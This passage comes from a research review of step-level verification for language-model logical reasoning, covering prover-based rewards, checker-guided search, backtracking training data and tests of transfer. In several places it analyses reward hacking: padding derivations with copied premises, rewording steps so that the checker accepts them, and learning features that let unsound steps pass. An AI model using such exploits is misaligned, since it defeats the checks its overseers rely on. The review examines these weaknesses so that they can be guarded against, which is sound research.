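The judges were not independent of the reward, because the Qwen judge had helped label the classifier's training data, as had another Gemma model. If these models share a tendency to accept some kind of bad step, training could produce more such steps and the scores would still rise. The reward is also an average over steps, so a model could raise it by copying out premises. Pham and colleagues don't report whether the derivations grew longer.

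The answer scores are better evidence because they depend on reference answers. Adding the step reward improved them at every model size, though by only 0.4 points for the 8B model on examination questions. This suggests that the models learned something useful from the step reward, but not that their steps became as sound as the judges' scores imply.

### Rejecting steps as the model writes them

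LogicTrack checks each step before the model can build on it. Hu and colleagues score a step from its fidelity to the premises and the prover Z3's verdict on the translated inference. The search then works as follows:

1. The model writes a step, and the checker scores it from 0 to 1.
2. If the score is at least 0.8 and the average so far is at least 0.5, the search accepts the step.
3. Otherwise it backtracks. The model receives the accepted steps and a short account of what went wrong, and tries again from that point.
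4. If two retries also fail, the search accepts the attempt with the highest score.

Because of the last rule, a finished derivation can contain steps that failed the check. Only these forced steps could pull the average below 0.5, since every other accepted step scores at least 0.8. Hu and colleagues don't give the two settings that determine whether a step Z3 can't decide may pass. If fidelity and verification count equally, such a step passes when the partial credit for undecided steps is at least 0.6.

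Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose for all seven models, with gains ranging from 0.2 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 7.8 for GPT-4o-mini. Individual results varied much more. The table shows percentages before and after adding the search. SARA is a set of tax-law questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Unverified steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 79.3 → 77.6 | 75.6 → 27.8 |
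| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | LogiQA | 62.5 → 65.9 | 63.1 → 68.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | SARA | 77.9 → 77.2 | 55.0 → 68.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ProofWriter | 54.3 → 79.9 | 37.5 → 23.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LogiQA | 61.9 → 54.5 | 46.3 → 16.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | ProofWriter | 100 → 99.5 | 24.6 → 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SARA | 52.9 → 63.6 | 39.1 → 9.9 |

Gemini's small loss of accuracy on FOLIO means little. The percentages fit a test set of 116 problems, so it got two fewer right. The fall in unverified steps is far too large to be chance. If each attempt at a step failed independently 75.6% of the time, three attempts would leave 43% of steps unverified. The actual figure was 27.8%, so retrying alone does not explain the fall. The feedback may have improved Gemini's reasoning, or it may have led it to reword steps so that the translator could handle them. Gemini's original rate of unverified steps was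 probably high because the translator handled its style badly, and its flat accuracy also fits the second explanation better.

With search, GPT-4o-mini answered about 51 more of 199 ProofWriter problems correctly. The search had no access to the labels, so this is a real improvement. On LogiQA, however, the model answered about 13 fewer of 176 problems correctly, even though its unverified share fell by almost two-thirds.

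Hu and colleagues also tried each half of the step score separately on SARA. With the fidelity check alone, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60% to 71%, but its unverified share also rose, from 33% to 37%. With both halves, accuracy reached 73% and the unverified share fell to 11%. Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more accurate with the fidelity check alone than with both. So most of the accuracy gain on SARA didn't require the logic to pass Z3's check. Checking that steps rest on the premises may have helped, or the models may have benefited only from extra attempts. Hu and colleagues don't report comparing these results with the same number of unguided retries, which would separate the two explanations.

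### Training on corrected mistakes

The search records rejected steps and their replacements. Hu and colleagues turned these records into about 6,000 training examples. Many contain a bad step, followed by a backtracking marker and the accepted continuation. A model trained on them can learn to write the marker itself, without a checker.

In one problem, the trained Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether Sally is not bitter. It first derived that Sally is not opaque, which was true but irrelevant. It then wrote the marker, started again and followed the chain of categories to "not bitter". Saparov and He found the same kind of valid but misleading step in InstructGPT's failed proofs, so learning to abandon such steps is useful.

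Average accuracy rose from 55% to 68% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 50% to 63% for Mistral-7B and from 66% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains are larger than those from the search, but some of them probably came from learning the answer format. On e-SNLI, where a model chooses among three relations between two sentences, Llama scored 22% before training, below the 33% expected from guessing, and 60% after.

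The steps did not become easier to verify. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, the unverified share rose from 38% to 46% for Mistral and from about 42% to 43% for Llama. Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that step quality improved, because verification-weighted accuracy rose. But that measure counts wrong answers as zero, so it rises when a model answers more questions correctly, even if its steps are no better. Dividing it by accuracy gives the verified share of steps in derivations with correct answers. This share stayed at about 58% for Llama and fell from 64% to 55% for Mistral.

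The abandoned steps may count as unverified, which would make the trained models look worse. But they can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Qwen trained on correct derivations without backtracking had an even higher unverified share on every benchmark.

*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem prover after the model has finished writing. It scores several complete responses to each problem and trains a model on the best ones. It also introduces "soft unification", a translation method meant to reduce the ambiguity of ordinary language. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 11.6% and o4-mini by 2% on logic and language-inference tasks.

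Hu and colleagues tested the released LogicReward model and reported an average accuracy of 43%, compared with 68% for their own trained Llama. This comparison is doubtful. The LogicReward model scored below the untrained Llama that both methods started from, which scored 55%, and it got only about two of 129 e-SNLI problems right. Guessing would do far better on e-SNLI, so the program that extracted the answers probably failed to recognise many of them.

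### Ordinary language or symbols?

Training can also use proofs that are correct by construction, so no checker has to select the examples. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 9,500 problems from FLD and 3,200 from PrOntoQA, writing the same reference proofs in four styles. One uses ordinary language. The structured symbolic style defines predicates, translates the facts into formulas and reasons with them. A filtered version keeps only the facts the proof needs, and a direct version skips the definitions.

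The table gives Llama's results in percent. The last three columns are the shares of derivations in which every step is valid, every step is used later, and every step applies a single rule, respectively.

| Training | FLD answers | FOLIO answers | Multi-LogiEval answers | All valid | All relevant | All single-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples | 41.0 | 46.5 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
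| Ordinary language | 67.5 | 57.1 | 71.3 | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Structured symbols | 63.2 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Filtered symbols | 66.7 | 54.7 | 50.8 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Direct symbols | 52.8 | 48.3 | 53.9 | 33.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |

Llama produced its best answers and most valid derivations with ordinary language, but about twice as many derivations made entirely of single-rule steps with the structured and direct symbolic styles. For Qwen, the structured symbolic style also had the higher validity rate, 35.3% to 27.6%. Symbols therefore help a model take small steps, but their effect on validity depends on the model.

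Training on every style made unused steps more common. After ordinary-language training, the share of Qwen's derivations with no unused steps fell from 35.1% to 5.4%. The trained models seem to have learned to make valid inferences without learning which ones a derivation needs.

### Better logic, or text the checker accepts?

A checker's mistakes do more harm when they guide a search or set a reward than when they only affect a measurement. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts at a hard step are sound, and that the checker accepts 90% of sound attempts and 10% of unsound ones. The checker then passes 26% of steps with one attempt and 59% with three independent attempts. If the search keeps a rejected attempt when all three fail, about 42% of the steps in the finished derivations are sound. That is about double the share without search, but nearly a third of the approved steps are unsound.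 Training on the approved steps would reinforce the unsound ones too, and if they share some feature that causes the checker to accept them, the model can learn to produce it.

DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided learned step judges because of this risk, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such judges can also be biased and poorly calibrated. Using a theorem prover removes some of these flaws, but the prover still relies on a language model to translate its input.

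Better-designed rewards can block particular ways of earning reward without sound reasoning. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to reward a step only if it is valid, consistent with earlier steps and not already implied by the deductions accepted so far, so repeating "Alex is a tumpus" earns nothing. On AR-LSAT's constraint puzzles, this raised accuracy by up to 11.4 points over the strongest answer-only training. *VeriLogic* (2026) gives no proof reward when a model claims that the premises leave a query unsettled, since the model may claim this merely because it failed to find a proof. Its checks cover the stated verdicts and the formal proofs, but not every step written in ordinary language.

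The most convincing evidence of sounder steps would come from a checker that had no part in the training. Zhou and colleagues come closest to this. They trained models on proofs that were already correct, and used GPT-4.1-mini to grade the steps but not to supply a reward. Fully valid derivations rose from 4.5% to 40.9%, an increase that is hard to attribute to the models learning to exploit the grader. However, some of it may come from learning FLD's format for citing premises, and GPT-4.1, a model related to the grader, wrote a small part of the training text.

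Yu and colleagues also trained the model on a small set of good derivations and then rewarded only its answers. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose during the second stage, although the reward did not directly target either. They got a similar result, with no loss of accuracy, when they added the two measures to the reward, but then they were testing the model on what it had been trained to maximise.

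Ling and colleagues' system, CRAFT, involves no training. It samples five derivations, removes steps whose wording is unusual within the group, links the rest into a graph and has the model write a new derivation from it. On FLD, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. The new derivations also scored higher on ROSCOE's measures of faithfulness, grammar, fluency and consistency with the problem, but none of these measures tests whether the conclusion follows.

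CRAFT assumes that steps shared by several derivations are more likely to be right, and Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this can amplify a shared mistake. On ProofWriter, a version that used only one derivation scored 97.8%, compared with 97.2% for the full method, so using several derivations did not improve the score there. Rewriting a derivation may be useful even without others to compare it with.

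Neither Pham and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues had people blindly grade derivations from before and after training. GRACE already has written criteria and trained annotators, who could grade a few hundred steps from a model trained with Z3's feedback. If Z3's checks showed an improvement but the annotators' grades did not, the model would have learned to pass the checks without making its derivations sounder.

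### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

Most of the evidence on transfer concerns final answers, not derivations. Zhou and colleagues' ordinary-language training raised accuracy on Multi-LogiEval, a benchmark not used in training, by 12 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen. On FOLIO, however, every trained version of Qwen scored below 63%, while the untrained model reached 69% with its best prompting method. The training problems needed at most 15 steps. Accuracy was about 10 points lower on problems needing 16 to 19 steps than on those needing 12 to 15, but still comparable to GPT-4o's.

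*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* trained models with formal checks and tested them on six benchmarks of mathematical, logical and general reasoning. Its 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models beat the strongest comparable methods by an average of 10.4% and 14.2%, which suggests that the training helps beyond formal logic. *Logic-Verified GRPO* suggests caution in crediting the formal checks, because both of its GRPO variants raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by 8 to 10 points. The main benefit of Z3's step-by-step rewards was better calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

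Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning data included nothing from SARA, so its tax-law questions offer a small test of whether fine-tuning improves the steps as well as the answers. Llama's accuracy on these questions rose from 53% to 63%, but its unverified share fell only from 39% to 38%. Qwen's accuracy rose by only one point, while its unverified share fell from 42% to 36%. Mistral got worse on both measures, with accuracy falling from 60% to 52%.
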